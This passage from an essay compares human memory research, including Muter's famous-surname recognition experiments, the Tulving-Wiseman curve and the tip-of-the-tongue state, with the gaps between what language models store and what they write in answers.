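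*Encoding specificity revisited* tested the explanation on 60 people by varying whether the word pairs had similar or opposite meanings. When the relation was the same at study and at generation, people recognised 46% or 53% of the words they generated. When the relation changed, they recognised 32% in one direction but 46% in the other. A mismatch in meaning therefore explains some of the failures but not all.

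In these terms, a prompt to a language model is a cue. "What is 7+8?" and "Is it true that 7+8=15?" give access to overlapping information in different ways, and the second need not be the better cue. The memory parallel therefore allows for gaps in both directions, unlike the parallel with two thresholds.

### Recognising famous names

The word-list experiments test memory for a recent event, while language models mostly answer questions about general knowledge. Two experiments by the psychologist Paul Muter are closer to that task.

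In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978), 54 students read 32 surnames, half of which belonged to someone famous before 1950, and were asked to circle those that did. There was no study phase. Later they saw a first name and a short description of each famous person and tried to supply the surname. Of the surnames they supplied correctly, they had failed to circle 53.4%.

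Caution could explain this, as it could explain GY's denials, if the students circled only names they were very sure of. Muter argued against this explanation, noting that students made more than twice as many false positives in recognition as wrong entries in recall. He also asked whether they had recognised a name but left it out because the person was not famous enough or became famous too late, and nobody said yes.

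Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, compared common surnames, such as Cooper, with rare ones, such as Kierkegaard. The 24 students recognised 45.8% of the common names and 47.4% of the rare ones. But among the names they later recalled, they had failed to recognise about 35% of the common ones and only 1.4% of the rare ones (two instances).

The false-alarm rates in this experiment allow a better check on caution. Students circled 14.9% of the common surnames that belonged to nobody famous and 5.4% of the rare ones. By the usual formulas, that gives

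common names: d′ = z(0.458) − z(0.149) ≈ 0.94, c ≈ 0.57

rare names: d′ = z(0.474) − z(0.054) ≈ 1.54, c ≈ 0.84

The students were more cautious about the rare names, yet the failure almost disappeared for those names. A conservative criterion therefore can't explain why common names were harder to recognise.

Muter favours an explanation that adds to the check-the-candidate theory the idea that a surname can bring to mind different people. People know of many Coopers, so the surname alone may bring to mind a neighbour, while "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore" leads to the novelist. Kierkegaard brings to mind at most one person, so anyone who can recall the name from a description will also recognise it.

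Some language model errors look similar. Gemma-2-9B seems to have confused the Volvo B58 bus with the BMW engine of the same name. An olive is a fruit to a botanist but not to most cooks, which might be why Gemma-2-2B completed a sentence by calling olives fruit and then denied it when asked. Ambiguity does not explain every case, since "7+8=15" has only one meaning. Researchers could test how much it explains by giving a model matched questions with ambiguous and unambiguous answers, then checking whether it rejects its own correct answers mainly when they are ambiguous.

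Tulving and a colleague, Sandra Wiseman, found in 1975 that a single curve fits the results of 40 conditions from 12 experiments on recent memory. If P is the overall share of words that people recognise, the share they recognise among the words they can recall is about

P + 0.5(P − P²)

This would be P if recognition and recall were unrelated, and 1 if people recognised every word they could recall. The formula gives a value much closer to P, such as 0.63 when P is 0.5.

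The audio benchmark *LongAudioSpan* allows the same comparison in language models. Where the open answers were clearly right or clearly wrong, the models chose the right option on about 66% of questions. Given that rate, the formula predicts that they would choose correctly on 77% of the questions they had also answered correctly without options, and they did so on 78%. The agreement may be a coincidence, because four options allow lucky guesses, the benchmark excludes many partly right answers, and the formula wasn't designed for language models. But it does suggest that an only modest link between recognition and recall is ordinary in people too, without any failure of awareness.

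### The tip of the tongue

Gekhman and colleagues liken their most extreme cases, right answers that a probe ranks first but the model never wrote, to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person cannot recall a word they know. They also note that psycholinguists separate understanding a word from producing it, and that Noam Chomsky separated linguistic competence from performance. They ask, without answering, whether language models might have a similar gap between the knowledge they store and what they can retrieve. Sok and colleagues took their study's title from the tip-of-the-tongue state.

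The comparison fits one feature of the results well. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state usually recognise the word once someone says it, and often know its first letter. Similarly, Gemma assigned a high probability of "True" to "Volvo Buses" in verification, though it never wrote that answer, and supplying the first token of an answer corrected many of the errors that Sok and colleagues studied.

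The comparison with the tip-of-the-tongue state leaves out the feeling of knowing the word. That state is almost the reverse of blindsight. DB had information about the patch but denied seeing it, whereas someone searching for a name claims to know it but cannot produce it. Gekhman and colleagues' models neither claimed nor denied knowing the answer. They wrote wrong answers, and the experiment did not record whether they registered that a better one was missing.

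Memory researchers study that feeling by asking people who have failed to recall something how likely they are to recognise it, and then testing their recognition. The method would carry over easily to language models. Researchers could ask a model that has answered wrongly, or declined to answer, whether it would recognise the right answer in a list, and then show it a list. The prediction would be a statement by the model about itself, which most of the gaps don't include.

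An accurate prediction would not prove that the model had access to the missing answer. Someone who follows baseball can predict that they would recognise a player's name because they know they are good at baseball questions. The model might likewise rely on the topic or on how hard the question looks, which is how some correctness probes succeed. Comparing predictions for questions of equal difficulty on the same topic would help to distinguish access to the answer from reliance on these cues.

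### Stored and active information

The two parallels overlap, because a name that someone can't recall is also outside their consciousness. Koriat describes the problem as one of the "accessibility to consciousness" of stored information. But an unrecalled name is stored and may have no effect on anything until the right cue brings it back, whereas the patch that DB pointed to was acting on his visual system at the time and guided his hand.

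Language models have a similar division. Facts learned in training are stored in the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, while hidden states exist only during a particular run. Most of the gaps about facts involve information in the weights, which an option list, a first token or a worked example can cue, so recall and recognition are a better parallel for these gaps than unconscious perception. The memory parallel also suits Gekhman and colleagues' probe, which reads a state the model computes only after the researcher supplies the answer.

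An injected concept is active while the model runs, and so is evidence given in the prompt, so these cases are closer to perception than to recall. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. A probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports, but the models often gave the common-sense answer. The objections about probes and missing denials matter most for cases like these. If a model denied noticing an injection and then, on the same trial, picked out the altered sentence without help, recall and recognition would not explain it, because the model would have had nothing to retrieve from memory.
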